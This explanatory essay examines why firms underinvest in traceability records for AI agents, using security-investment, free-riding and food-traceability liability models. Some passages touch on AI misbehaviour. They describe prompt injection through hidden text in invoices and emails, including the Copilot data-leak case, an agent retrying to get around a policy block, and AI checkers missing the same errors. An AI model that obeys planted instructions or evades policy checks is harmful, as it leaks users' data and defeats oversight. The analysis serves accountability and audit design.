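# Why firms underinvest in AI agent traceability before incidents happen

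## What an agent's records are, what they cost and who benefits

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools, such as making payments, changing files or sending messages, with limited human direction. Its mistakes take effect directly, in a bank account or a customer database, whereas a chatbot produces text that a person can use or ignore. Commercial agents are recent. OpenAI released its first, a browser-operating agent called Operator, in January 2025, as the legal scholar Kolt noted in *Governing AI Agents* (2026).

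An AI agent usually involves two kinds of firm, a developer that builds the model or the agent and a deployer that uses it in a business. Either can keep records of what the agent does. Those records determine the agent's traceability, which is the ability to reconstruct afterwards what it did, in what context and on whose authority. The records are often sparse until something goes wrong or an auditor asks for them, but sparse records don't always mean underinvestment. In economics, a firm underinvests when it stops spending even though one more dollar would bring society more than a dollar of benefit. A firm that logs very little may have correctly judged that more logging is not worth its cost. To tell whether it is underinvesting, one has to know what the records contain, what they cost and who benefits from them.

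### One invoice, two records

Suppose a clerk asks an agent to pay a supplier's invoice. The agent reads the invoice, looks up the supplier in a database, asks a manager to approve the amount, and sends the money. Six weeks later, the supplier complains that the payment has not arrived. The table compares a full record of the task with a thin one.

| Step | Full record | Thin record |
|---|---|---|
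| Instruction | The clerk's identity and exact words, and the agent's standing instructions | A session number |
| Reading the invoice | The complete text that reached the model, including any hidden text | A file name |
| Database query | The query and the bank details that came back | "Database call: success" |
| Choosing what to do | Model version, written reasoning, failed attempts and retries | Model name, length of the output |
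| Approval | The manager's name, the time, and the amount and account approved | Nothing |
| Payment | Amount, account number and the bank's reply | "Payment call: success" |

A log is a stored, time-stamped record of one event. A trace links the logs of one task, from the instruction to the final action. Engineers call each timed step a span. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines traces as complete records of every model call, tool call and change of state. Provenance is the recorded origin of the agent's parts and inputs: the model version, the prompt, the data, the tools, and the person or other agent that gave the instruction.

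With the thin record, the firm knows that its agent looked something up and paid someone. It does not know whether the database held a false account number, a fraudster hid instructions in the invoice (an attack known as prompt injection) or the model misread a digit. Each of these problems has a different culprit and needs a different repair. The record is therefore too thin for attribution, which means linking a harm to the party or component that caused it.

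In 2025 researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal confidential data. Microsoft fixed the flaw, but the public notices left out the information needed to explain why the assistant complied. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) says an investigator would need the email as the system received it, the intermediate prompts, the outputs, the model's reasoning and the history of changes to its defences. The paper recommends that developers and deployers store complete inputs and outputs by default, for both the model and the software around it. Even these records may not fully explain an incident, because a model's written reasoning does not always reflect what drove its answer.

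Default settings often produce something closer to the right-hand column. *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (2026) reports that Agentverse, a platform that hosts agents, offered users only a rolling window of recent log lines, with no searchable history or tracing. OpenTelemetry, a widely used open standard for software monitoring, has conventions for AI systems. In *the otel genai spec has an implicit reader*, the software company TinyFish pointed out that these conventions leave message content off by default and have no field for a human approval or the action it authorised. TinyFish considers this a reasonable design for debugging, which is what the conventions are for.

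Some of the evidence never passes through the agent. In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) describe a hypothetical bank whose mortgage assistant steers a customer towards an unsuitable loan. To investigate, the bank must find out which model version was live, which prompt template it used, who approved the release and whether anyone made an emergency change. They write that in many current deployments these details are scattered across experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads.

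### Five conditions for a usable audit

More logging does not by itself make an agent auditable. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) sets out five conditions that a record must meet before an auditor can reach a defensible verdict. In its running example, an agent reads customer records, drafts an email and sends it on an employee's behalf. The next day, the recipient reports that the email disclosed something it should not have.

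Action recoverability is how much of what an agent did can be reconstructed from its records. Nian and colleagues split it into coverage, the share of relevant actions that appear in the record, and fidelity, the average share of the necessary fields that survive for each recorded action. If reconstructing a payment takes five fields and the log keeps only one, a firm that records every payment scores 100% on coverage but 20% on fidelity.

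Lifecycle coverage concerns the context around an agent's actions. Suppose a policy check blocked the first email the agent tried to send, and a human approved a modified version on the second attempt. An auditor who sees only the database query and the final email cannot tell whether the run was clean or the agent retried to get around the policy.

Responsibility attribution requires a record of the whole chain behind an action. When one agent delegates to a second, which calls an outside service through a third party's add-on, a log of the last call identifies only what directly carried out the action. Evidence integrity requires protecting records from later tampering. The weakest level is no protection. The next level lets users add records but not delete them. A stronger level links entries with cryptographic hashes, so that altering one breaks the links after it. The strongest uses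 digitally signed entries that an outsider can verify.

The remaining condition, policy checkability, is the one that a small omission damages most. Suppose a rule requires user approval before an agent calls a certain tool. Checking the rule against a record has three possible results: the agent complied, it violated the rule, or the matter is undecidable. A verdict is possible only if every field needed to decide the rule appears somewhere in the relevant steps. If the log format has no field for approvals, the result is undecidable for every call to that tool, however much the firm logs. A firm could keep ten million payment entries in such a format and be unable to show that a manager approved any of them.

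A firm cannot repair inadequate records later. Analysts can sometimes infer who did what from surviving text, but they cannot restore a field that left no trace, and signing a record today does not show whether someone altered it yesterday. The firm therefore has to decide what to record before anyone knows which question an investigator will ask.

The framework covers only rules that a machine can check, so it leaves out rules such as "do not disclose information that could identify the customer". Nian and colleagues give no guidance on what score is high enough, and they have not yet carried out a complete audit of a deployed system.

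### What records cost

Delay is the best-measured burden of keeping records, and it is small. Nian and colleagues report on their own program, Aegis, which intercepts each tool call before it runs, checks it against policy and writes a signed record. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, Aegis added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, and no more than 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of calls. A language model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond. For a firm whose agents make 10,000 tool calls a day, the median delay would add up to about 83 seconds a day.

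Nian and colleagues cite this number in reply to the objection that auditability is too costly or too invasive, but it addresses only part of that objection. The measurement covers extracting the call's contents, the network round trip, classification and the policy check. It leaves out the time a call spends waiting for human approval, the engineers who install the system, long-term storage, the staff who read the records, and any privacy or legal consequences. Aegis also wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. At that rate, 10,000 harmless calls a day would produce about 120 false alarms, and clearing them would probably take far more time than the milliseconds measured.

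Engineering costs depend on how many components the firm has to connect. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) describes a system of five agents that each write their own log, so tracing one request requires joining the logs of every agent it reached. The common standard is also unfinished. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* still had the status "Development" in April 2026, so a firm that builds on it early may have to redo some of the work.

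The storage that agent records need is easy to underestimate. In *The Hidden Footprint*, Yu, Gui and colleagues (2026) measured a working system that prepares supply-chain quotes. The median task left 715 kilobytes on disk, but one left 131 megabytes while producing only 2.6 megabytes of output. At that system's average, 10,000 rounds of work a day would add about 560 gigabytes daily if nobody deleted anything. Much of this data is repeated. By storing each repeated block only once, Yu and colleagues shrank the records of seven agent frameworks (toolkits for building agents) by factors of 4.8 to 32.7 and could still restore the same conversation history. They consider the price of disks a lesser concern than the duties of keeping data, such as governing it and deleting it on time.

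Someone also has to read the records. Kolt expects monitoring to be costly where agents work faster and on a larger scale than people can. AI systems can do some of the reading. *Insights Generator* (2026) reports tests of five such systems, each of which searched collections of agent traces for faults. Depending on the system, an analysis took 15 to 48 minutes on average and cost $5 to $44 in model fees. That is cheap for an investigation after an accident, but the fees would add up if a firm ran these analyses daily across many agents. A person would also still have to act on the findings.

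Full traces contain whatever users typed and whatever the agent looked up, so they create a new privacy risk. An early version of OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations* required tools that capture prompts to let firms turn the capture off, and listed data privacy as the first reason. Developers also limit retention. Ezell and colleagues report that, as of 2025, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and both Anthropic and OpenAI offered approved customers the option of having nothing stored unless the law required it. In the invoice case, a record kept for 30 days would be deleted before a complaint arrived at six weeks.

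Legal exposure is the hardest cost to estimate. A firm has to decide whether to keep a trace before it knows whether the trace would clear the firm or prove that a manager ignored a warning.

### Who gains from them

The deployer gets the most immediate benefit, easier debugging. In the five-agent system described above, traces let engineers connect a wrong answer to the model call, tool call or routing decision that produced it. Records also speed up recovery. Yu and colleagues found that agents could resume their work after a restart in all six frameworks that kept a complete history, but not in the one that kept only partial records. In a dispute like the mortgage case, the bank can also show what its assistant was set up to do and who approved it.

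These gains all come when something fails. When Yu and colleagues turned storage off entirely in five frameworks, the agents did about as well on a short set of retrieval tasks. So when nothing goes wrong, the firm is paying for records that don't help with the work itself.

Other people benefit as well. The bank's customer has a better chance of a correction or compensation if the bank can establish what the assistant advised. An injured third party, such as a person whose data the agent emailed to a stranger, may depend entirely on the trace. Kolt stresses that visibility into an agent's conduct matters for proving causation, which a court requires to impose liability. Yet the developer or deployer often holds the reasoning logs and system details, and Ezell and colleagues observe that developers have poor incentives to share some of what they learn.

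Firms that use the same model gain too, usually without knowing it. Hadfield and Koh (2025) point out in *An Economy of AI Agents* that copies of one agent working in many firms can make correlated mistakes. A trace that explains one deployer's failure may therefore reveal a risk to hundreds of others, if it identifies the exact model version. Records of past behaviour can also help future trading partners avoid or punish an agent that has broken its agreements. Hadfield and Koh caution, however, that longer memories are not always better, since they can drive business towards a few agents with long, favourable histories. Insurers could use records to estimate how often agents fail and how much the failures cost, and regulators could use them to spot emerging problems and judge whether their rules work.

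Traceability is a partial public good because part of the benefit goes to the firm that pays for it and part goes to others whom the firm cannot charge. The firm can sometimes capture more of the benefit. A large customer may pay extra for a supplier with good records, and an insurer may offer a discount. But nobody pays the firm when a warning from its records prevents an accident at another company. The benefit to that company is an externality, meaning a cost or benefit that falls on people outside the decision that produced it. The harm to a person whose data leaked is also an externality, unless the law makes the firm pay for it.

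Liability law is meant to do that. In Kolt's account, it aims to compensate those harmed and to make developers and users of agents more careful. Under strict liability, a party must pay for harm it caused whether or not it was careless, so the person whose data leaked would have to prove the harm and its cause but not fault. Hadfield and Koh note that even strict product liability has acquired exceptions for harms that a producer could not foresee. Under negligence, a party pays only if it took less care than the law requires. The claimant must then also prove carelessness, for instance that the firm let its agent send customer data without any check, and much of the proof is in the firm's own files. A presumption can ease that burden by requiring the court to treat a fact as proved unless the other side disproves it. If a court presumed that the agent caused the leak, a firm with a full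 trace might be able to rebut the claim, while a firm that had kept only "email call: success" would have little evidence to use in its defense.

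## Investment models: why a firm gains less from logging than society does

A firm deciding whether to log its AI agent's actions will compare the cost with the losses it expects to avoid. Suppose the agent has a 5% chance each year of causing a serious incident, such as emailing customer records to strangers, and that an incident would do $2,000,000 of harm. The firm would bear $400,000 of that in refunds, repairs and lost business, and customers and other companies would bear the rest. Full logging costs $30,000 a year and cuts the harm from an incident by 40%, for the firm and for everyone else, because staff find the fault sooner.

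| | The firm | Society, including the firm |
|---|---|---|
| Harm if an incident happens | $400,000 | $2,000,000 |
| Expected harm per year, at 5% | $20,000 | $100,000 |
| Yearly saving from logging, at 40% | $8,000 | $40,000 |
| Yearly cost of logging | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Net result | −$22,000 | +$10,000 |

The firm declines to invest in logging, which makes financial sense for it because even logs that eliminated its losses would save it only $20,000 a year. But society forgoes a net gain of $10,000 a year, so the firm is underinvesting.

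That conclusion depends on the example's figures, which are invented. If the yearly chance of an incident were below 3.75%, logging would cost society more than it saved, and the firm would be right not to log. The firm would want to log only if the chance rose above 18.75%, or if it had to bear at least three-quarters of the harm. A firm with a new agent has little history from which to estimate the real figures.

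### How much protection is worth buying

The example offers a yes-or-no choice, but firms usually decide how much to spend. *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) provides the standard model of that decision. The model covers a firm protecting one set of information, such as a customer list, over a single period.

The model starts with the money the firm would lose in a breach, λ, and the probability that someone attempts one, t. Multiplying them gives the potential loss, L. Vulnerability, v, is the probability that an attempt succeeds if the firm spends nothing more on security. The firm's expected loss is therefore vL.

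The firm then spends an amount z. The breach-probability function, S(z, v), gives the chance that an attempt still succeeds after that spending. Gordon and Loeb assume that S equals v when the firm spends nothing, and that information which is already perfectly safe stays safe. They also assume that each extra dollar lowers S by less than the dollar before it, and that enough spending brings S as close to zero as the firm likes. The firm's net benefit is the reduction in its expected loss minus what it spent:

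[v − S(z, v)] × L − z

The expected net benefit of spending is largest where one more dollar reduces the expected loss by exactly one dollar. The first-order condition is −S_z(z*, v) × L = 1, where S_z is the rate at which S changes with spending and z* is the best amount to spend.

One family of functions that meets the assumptions is S = v/(αz + 1)^β, where α and β measure how productive the spending is. If v = 0.5, L = $400,000, α = 0.00001 and β = 1, the firm expects to lose $200,000 without extra spending, and its best choice is to spend $41,421. That lowers the chance of a successful attack from 50% to about 35% and saves about $58,600 in expected losses. The firm stops there, although it still expects to lose about $141,400, because the next dollar would save less than a dollar. If v were 0.25 or less and the other figures stayed the same, the firm should spend nothing extra.

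In Gordon and Loeb's other family of functions, S = v^(αz + 1), highly vulnerable information is very expensive to protect. With the same L and α, spending is worthwhile only for vulnerabilities between roughly 10% and 70%. A firm with highly vulnerable systems may then be right not to spend on protecting them, since a small investment barely reduces the probability of a breach.

For both families, Gordon and Loeb proved that the best amount to spend is always less than 1/e of the expected loss, or about 37%. For many functions in these families it is far less, and in the first family with β = 1 it never exceeds 25%. So a firm can spend the right amount for itself and still face most of its expected loss.

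The 37% bound does not hold for every function. In both families, each further dollar removes the same or a smaller percentage of the remaining risk than the last. *Investing in Cybersecurity*, a later review of the model, reports that Lelarge and Baryshnikov extended the bound to a broader class of functions. But *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* (Willemson, 2006) gives functions that exceed it. It uses S = v(1 − z/b)^k to model threats that a firm can remove completely by spending an amount b. Each dollar then removes a growing percentage of the remaining risk as spending approaches b. With k just above 2, the best amount to spend is close to 50% of the expected loss, and a slightly modified version of the function meets all of Gordon and Loeb's original conditions. Without a technical requirement about the curve's smoothness, k can fall towards 1 and the best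 amount approaches 100%.

Fixed costs also raise the percentage. Gordon and Loeb assume that the firm is adding to security it already has. A firm that must first connect its agents to a logging system pays a large sum before it gets any benefit.

Logging probably resembles Willemson's case more than the original two families of functions. Because one missing field can prevent an auditor from reaching a verdict, the last field a firm adds may be worth more than all the earlier ones. The 37% figure is therefore a poor guide for setting a logging budget. Willemson also cautions that nobody has shown that any of these functions matches how risk falls as spending rises in a real firm.

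### Adding other people's losses

In the 2002 model, λ includes only the firm's own losses. Gordon, Loeb, Lucyshyn and Zhou extended the model in 2015 to include the losses a breach causes others. The first-order condition keeps its form, but L becomes the firm's potential loss plus everyone else's. The firm still bases its spending only on its own potential loss.

In the calculation above, the firm stopped spending at $41,421. If outsiders stood to lose another $1,600,000, the best amount for society to spend would be about $216,000, more than five times as much.

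Where the 37% rule holds, society could want the firm to spend at most 37% of the combined expected loss, which exceeds the firm's own ceiling by 37% of the expected loss to others. In the opening example, the firm's ceiling would be about $7,400 a year and society's about $36,800, and the $30,000 logging system falls between them. These ceilings are only a rough guide, because the system in the example is a single lump of spending.

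The extension shows why a firm that weighs its own losses correctly will tend to spend too little. Calculating the shortfall requires an estimate of the harm to outsiders, which firms have the least reason to collect. Like the original model, the extension assumes that the firm is indifferent to risk and knows the probabilities. It also leaves out catastrophic losses and conflicts of interest between senior managers and the head of security, two omissions that Gordon and Loeb note in the original.

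### A log is not a lock

Spending in these models makes a breach less likely, whereas a log helps mainly after an incident has begun. Suppose a faulty agent sends 100 wrong emails an hour. If staff with good traces find the fault after six hours instead of ten, the agent sends 600 wrong emails instead of 1,000. The incident was just as likely to happen, but the harm is 40% smaller. In Gordon and Loeb's terms, the log reduces the loss λ and leaves the vulnerability v roughly unchanged. The arithmetic for a single firm is the same, since only the expected loss matters, but different parties benefit.

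LoJack, a hidden transmitter that helps police find stolen cars, is a parallel case in which the benefits to others have been measured. Thieves cannot see the transmitter, so it does not make the owner's car less likely to be stolen, but thieves who know that some cars have one face a greater risk whichever car they take. Ayres and Levitt (1998), in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, found that car theft fell sharply where LoJack became available. They estimated that in high-crime areas an additional unit brought society benefits worth up to 15 times its cost, while the people who installed it received less than 10% of those benefits. A visible lock, by contrast, may harm neighbours by sending the thief to their cars.

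Agent logs are only partly comparable to LoJack, whose wider benefit came from deterring thieves. Logs might similarly deter a fraudster who hides instructions in invoices, or a supplier who ships careless software, but deterrence does not reduce ordinary errors, such as a model misreading a digit. For those errors, logs benefit outsiders through shorter incidents, compensation and warnings to other users of the same model.

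A firm can also gain more from attribution than society does. If a trace lets a deployer recover $100,000 from a software supplier, the deployer's gain is the supplier's loss. Society benefits only if the prospect of paying makes suppliers more careful. A firm that expects to win many such disputes could have reason to log more than is socially worthwhile.

### When several firms run the chain

The analysis so far has assumed that one firm makes the decision alone. Now suppose a travel company's agent asks a hotel group's agent for a room, and the hotel group's agent calls a payment company's tool. If the customer is charged twice, finding out why may require records from all three firms.

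Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, analysed how much effort people make when a system's reliability depends on all of them. He distinguished three cases:

- Total effort: reliability depends on the sum of everyone's efforts, as when builders work on a single wall.
- Weakest link: reliability depends on the smallest effort, as when an enemy attacks the lowest part of the wall.
- Best shot: reliability depends on the largest effort, as when there are several walls and only the highest matters.

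In the total-effort case, the party with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the work and everyone else free rides. That party counts only its own benefit, so it does less than is best for society. Someone else might also be able to do the work at lower cost. If participants are identical, adding more of them raises the socially best amount of effort but leaves the actual total unchanged. The best-shot case gives the same results.

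In the weakest-link case, the party with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost sets the level of effort, because nobody gains by doing more than the least careful participant. If the parties are identical, the best level for each is also the best for society, but they could still get stuck at a lower level because each will match a partner who does little. If their costs differ, reliability falls as more parties join, because a larger group is more likely to include one with very high costs.

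The case that fits the travel booking depends on what the records are for. Reconstructing the double charge is mostly a weakest-link problem. If each firm in a chain has an 80% chance of holding a usable record, the records will be complete about half the time for a three-firm chain and about a third of the time for a five-firm chain. Neighbouring firms can fill some of the gaps. The travel company can record what it sent to the hotel group's agent and what came back, but not why that agent acted as it did.

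Finding a defect in a model that all three firms use is closer to a best-shot problem, since one thorough trace may be enough. Estimating how often such agents fail is closer to a total-effort problem, because every firm's incident data improves the estimate. Free riding is therefore most likely for benefits that extend beyond the chain. Within the chain, the main danger is that one firm has little to gain from good records.

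The distinction affects which liability rule would work. Varian shows that under total effort, the right incentive comes from making the party that can reduce the risk at the lowest cost pay for the others' losses. Under weakest link, strict liability does not generally produce the right effort, but a negligence rule can, because each party avoids paying only if it meets the required standard of care. This suggests that when a trace crosses several firms, each firm should be held to a recording standard, rather than one firm paying for everything.

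*Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) covers a related problem, in which one party's carelessness reduces the value of another's precautions. Its main case is airline baggage. An airline can screen the bags it checks in, but it has no time to screen bags transferred from other airlines. In the paper's numerical example, an airline that doesn't screen has a 20% chance of an explosion from its own bags. A partner airline that doesn't screen adds a 10% chance of an explosion from a transferred bag. An explosion costs 1,000 and screening costs 185. The table gives one airline's expected cost.

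| | The other airline screens | The other airline does not |
|---|---|---|
| This airline screens | 185 | 285 |
| This airline does not | 200 | 280 |

An airline saves a net 15 by screening if the other airline screens, and loses a net 5 if the other doesn't. The outcome is therefore stable if both screen or if neither does, although each would pay 95 less if both screened than if neither did. Both outcomes are stable whenever screening costs between 180 and 200. Below 180, each airline would screen whatever the other did, and above 200 neither would.

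The incentive can be much weaker on a computer network, where one infected machine can infect all the others. With the same probabilities and loss, and with no other firm protected, a firm would pay up to 180 for protection on a two-firm network but only up to about 77 on a ten-firm network. Kunreuther and Heal show that this amount approaches zero as the network grows.

Agent records have some of the same structure. The travel company's trace is worth less if it stops where the hotel group's systems begin, so each firm's reason to log depends partly on whether its partners do. But unlike an airline, a firm with good records still gets the full benefit for faults inside its own systems, so logging is probably less likely to collapse completely than the network model implies.

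When firms are stuck in this way, coordination can help without any payment. Kunreuther and Heal suggest that an airline association could require screening and let members refuse bags from airlines that do not comply. A payment network or a large buyer could similarly refuse requests from agents that do not pass along a trace identifier.

In theory, liability would also solve the airlines' problem, because an airline that had to pay for the damage its bags did to others would screen at any cost below 300. But someone has to establish which airline the bag came from. After a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988, investigators needed many months of forensic work to identify the bag and its origin. Kunreuther and Heal conclude that the cost of such disputes favours leaving each party with its own losses unless negligence is clear. Traces could make similar disputes over AI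 agents cheaper to settle, so a firm that does not keep them also weakens the liability that might have made it careful.

### Food companies built traceability unprompted

All of these models predict too little protection in at least some circumstances. The strongest evidence that markets often supply enough traceability comes from food. In *Traceability in the U.S. Food Supply* (2004), a study for the US Department of Agriculture, Golan, Krissoff and colleagues examined fresh produce, grain and oilseeds, and cattle and beef. They reviewed market studies, spoke with officials and industry associations, and interviewed companies by telephone, then visited packing plants, slaughterhouses, grain elevators (depots that store grain from many farms) and distribution centres. They asked each company how its tracking system worked, what it cost and how long it had existed.

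Golan and colleagues found that companies had built a substantial capacity to trace food, mostly for business reasons and not because regulations required it. Tracking helped companies control their stock, limit the size of recalls and sell products with qualities that buyers cannot see, such as being organically grown. In the cereal industry, stocks fell from over 8% of the value of yearly shipments in 1958 to about 3% in 1996, which they link partly to better tracking.

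Food traceability systems varied widely in what Golan and colleagues call breadth (how much information a system records), depth (how far along the supply chain it reaches) and precision (how small a unit it can pinpoint). Produce companies label boxes in the field or packing house because fruit spoils and varies in quality. Most grain is traceable only to the elevator. Elevators test the grain, so tracing it to a particular field would usually add cost but little benefit. Golan and colleagues regard this variation as a sign of efficiency. By the same reasoning, a firm may need few details of how an AI agent prepared a payment if a reliable check of the amount and account follows.

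Fast-food chains and other large buyers also corrected some market failures by demanding traceable supplies and hiring outside auditors to verify them. One auditor, the American Institute of Baking, inspected 5,954 US food facilities in 2002. *Traceability for Food Safety and Quality Assurance* (2003), a companion paper by the same economists, argues that a system-wide mandate is rarely the best policy because it can force companies with working systems to rebuild them. It favors rules about results, such as how quickly a company can recall a product.

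Even so, they found a gap in monitoring after companies sell their food. Few companies would gain from monitoring the nation's health to learn who became ill after eating it. Such a system would be very expensive, and most of the outbreaks it detected would involve someone else's product. The benefit to consumers and the industry as a whole could still exceed the cost, so the USDA Economic Research Service saw a role for government monitoring. In the United States, this includes networks that track foodborne illness and link public health laboratories. The economists also acknowledged that a company may trace too little because it ignores patients' medical costs and the sales its competitors lose in a scare, or because it values staying anonymous.

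The study is valuable because it looked at what companies did, but it does not establish that they did enough. The interviews were informal, the researchers generally did not check the answers against company records, and some of the companies were probably better than average. The researchers compared private and social benefits only qualitatively. A company can balance its own costs and benefits well and still harm outsiders, as the opening example shows.

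Food companies' tracking records saved them money every day by reducing stock, whereas for many deployers of AI agents, a full trace is useful mainly when something fails. The case for leaving traceability to the market is therefore strongest where traces are used daily, such as at a developer that constantly debugs its agent, and weaker for a deployer whose agent seems to work. The gap in food traceability also has a close counterpart with AI agents. A person whose data an agent leaked may never learn of it, and no single deployer would profit from running a register of such harms across all firms.

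### Unverified work as an externality

Some failures of AI agents resemble success. An agent can write software that passes every test but contains a security flaw, and the firm may book the work as a gain for months. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, built a theory around this problem. They argue that as agents make work cheap, the scarce resource becomes people's capacity to check it. The work that nobody checks creates what they call a "Trojan Horse" externality, X_A:

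X_A = (1 − τ)(1 − s_v)L_a

L_a is the amount of work that agents do, s_v is the share of it that people can afford to verify, and τ measures how closely the agents follow human intent, from 0 to 1. Suppose agents complete 10,000 tasks, people can verify 60% of them, and τ is 0.95. The externality is 0.05 × 0.4 × 10,000, or 200 tasks that look finished but don't match what people wanted. It is zero if people verify everything or if the agents are perfectly aligned.

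In this theory, work goes unverified for two reasons. Sometimes checking is possible but costs more than the firm has budgeted. As in the opening example, the firm then accepts the risk because its own expected loss is smaller than the cost of checking, and others bear the remaining risk. In other cases no budget would be enough, for instance because the consequences take years to appear.

A firm can cheaply use a second AI system to check the first one's work. Catalini and colleagues warn that if the two systems have similar designs and training, they will tend to miss the same errors. The share of work recorded as verified would then rise while hidden errors accumulated.

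Their main remedy is to make deployers pay for the harm they cause, by requiring them to buy insurance or set aside funds. Under full liability, the firm in the opening example would save $40,000 a year by logging instead of $8,000, so it would buy the system. But insurers cannot price a risk they cannot observe, so Catalini and colleagues want regulators to require standard incident reports and auditable traces first. They also expect the market to produce too few shared collections of rare failures, because a firm that keeps its collection private gains an advantage while its competitors repeat the same mistakes.

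The theory explains why unchecked work might accumulate, but Catalini and colleagues do not estimate τ or s_v for real firms, so it does not show how much there is. The formula also measures the amount of work, not money lost, so an awkward sentence in a draft and a payment to the wrong account could each count as one failed task.

Storing a trace raises the verifiable share only if it makes checking cheap enough for someone to do it. Suppose a reviewer earns $60 an hour and needs 20 minutes to check a payment without a trace, but four minutes with one. The trace cuts the cost of a check from $20 to $4. A firm willing to spend $5 per check would then start checking its payments, but a firm willing to spend only $2 would leave its stored traces unread.

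## Liability models: when the record can incriminate its keeper

A firm that had to pay for all the harm its AI agent caused would have a strong reason to keep records that help limit it. In practice, a firm pays only when someone can connect the harm to it, and its own logs are often the best evidence of that connection. Logging can therefore reduce the harm an agent does and still raise the firm's legal costs. Whether liability encourages logging depends on whether the firm saves more from the reduced harm than it loses from the added evidence, and on how courts treat missing records.

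### Tracing a fault back through a chain

Much of the formal work on traceability and liability concerns food. *Traceability, Liability and Incentives for Food Safety and Quality* (Sumner and Pouliot, 2006) models a chain in which farms sell to marketers (any firms between the farm and the shopper) and marketers sell to consumers. A farm or a marketer can make food unsafe. Strict liability applies, so an injured consumer's main obstacle is finding the source.

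In the model, traceability is a probability. T_m is the chance that a consumer can trace unsafe food to the marketer that sold it, and T_f is the chance that the marketer can trace it onward to the farm. The chance of tracing it all the way to the farm is therefore T_m × T_f. Let A be the harm from a unit of unsafe food, and let g_m and g_f be the chances that the marketer and the farm make it unsafe. The expected harm per unit then divides as follows:

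- The marketer pays T_m × g_m × A for its own faults, plus T_m × (1 − T_f) × g_f × A for farm faults that it cannot trace back.
- The farm pays T_m × T_f × g_f × A.
- Consumers bear (1 − T_m) × (g_m + g_f) × A without compensation.

Suppose A is $1,000, the marketer makes 2% of units unsafe and the farm 3%, T_m is 50% and T_f is 40%. The expected harm is $50 a unit, of which the marketer pays $19, the farm pays $6 and consumers bear $25.

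Each firm also decides how much effort, e, to put into safety. A marketer adds effort until the cost of a little more equals what it gains from the lower risk:

c′(e) = −g_m′(e) × A × [T_m + (1 − T_m)/M]

Here c′ is the cost of a little more effort, −g_m′ is the resulting fall in risk, and M is the number of marketers. The bracket is the share of the harm that the marketer takes into account. In it, T_m comes from liability and (1 − T_m)/M comes from the price. Consumers pay less for food when they expect uncompensated harm, but they can observe only the industry's average safety. A single marketer's improvement therefore raises the price by only 1/M of its value, and its competitors free ride on it.

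With 10 marketers and a T_m of 20%, the bracket equals 28%. With 100 marketers, it is just under 21%. It reaches 100% only if there is one marketer or tracing never fails. The farm's condition has the same form, with T_m × T_f in place of T_m and the number of farms in place of M.

T_m also appears in the farm's condition, so poor tracing at the link nearest the consumer weakens the farm's incentive too, no matter how well the marketer can trace its supplies. This is one of the main results of the later version of the paper, *Traceability, Liability, and Incentives for Food Safety and Quality* (Pouliot and Sumner, 2008).

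In a chain of AI firms, the deployer corresponds to the marketer and the agent developer to the farm, while the model developer adds a third link. Suppose an injured person has a 30% chance of tracing a harm to the deployer, and each firm has an 80% chance of tracing a fault to the next firm up the chain. The table shows the chance of tracing the harm to each firm, and how two improvements would change it.

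| | Deployer | Agent developer | Model developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 30% | 24% | 19% |
| Perfect tracing from agent developer to model developer | 30% | 24% | 24% |
| Tracing to the deployer improves to 90% | 90% | 72% | 58% |

Better records at the deployer triple the exposure of every firm in the chain, whereas perfect records at the far end barely change it. Yet the deployer has little reason to keep better records. In the food example, raising T_m from 50% to 80% would increase the marketer's expected liability from $19 to about $30 a unit, while raising T_f from 40% to 80% would cut it to $13. The marketer therefore gains from its suppliers' traceability but loses from its own. Sumner and Pouliot note that this fits farmers' reports that some marketers demand better traceability from them. A deployer might likewise insist on detailed records from its agent developer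 while keeping few of its own.

The model treats the two parties' faults as independent, but Sumner and Pouliot describe a case where they aren't. A farmer sprays too late and leaves pesticide on fruit, and a marketer that knows of the risk neglects to wash it. Because the marketer is liable, tracing the fruit to the farm doesn't increase the farmer's liability. An agent developer could similarly escape blame for an error that the deployer's approval step should have caught.

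Foodborne illness also seems to rarely lead to a legal claim. Sumner and Pouliot cite an estimate of 0.09 to 0.45 legal cases per 100,000 illnesses. Consumers won compensation in 31.4% of 175 US lawsuits resolved between 1987 and 1997, but in almost 42% of those in which they had identified a specific pathogen. Better evidence about the cause may explain the difference, although stronger cases may also be easier to investigate.

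### The value of staying anonymous

Sumner and Pouliot assume that tracing costs nothing and that its quality is set from outside the firm. They ask how better traceability would affect safety, not whether a firm would choose it. A deployer of AI agents usually chooses how traceable they are, and it pays for the logs.

A marketer that chose to become more traceable could recover some of its extra liability by charging more. In the model, consumers pay more for traceable food because they have a better chance of compensation. Raising T_m from 50% to 60% in the example would be worth $5 a unit to them even if the food became no safer. But this works only when the buyers are the people at risk and can tell that the records have improved. If an AI agent leaked the data of someone who wasn't the deployer's customer, a more traceable deployer would take on the extra liability without receiving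 a higher price.

Models in which firms choose their own traceability give mixed results. Souza Monteiro and Caswell, in *Optimal choice of Voluntary traceability as a food risk management tool*, found that a supply chain may end up with no traceability, depending on the system's cost and whether the industry bears the full damage from unsafe food. *Impact of Traceability Technology Adoption in Food Supply Chain Networks* reports that a retailer can do better with partial than with full traceability.

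Even a firm with a good safety record may value anonymity, the USDA Economic Research Service noted, citing work by Starbird and Amanor-Boadu from 2003. A careful producer can still have an accident, and being easy to identify then brings liability and bad publicity. Hobbs (2006) writes in *Liability and Traceability in Agri-Food Supply Chains* that worries about confidentiality, privacy and liability had held back a national system for tracing cattle in the United States.

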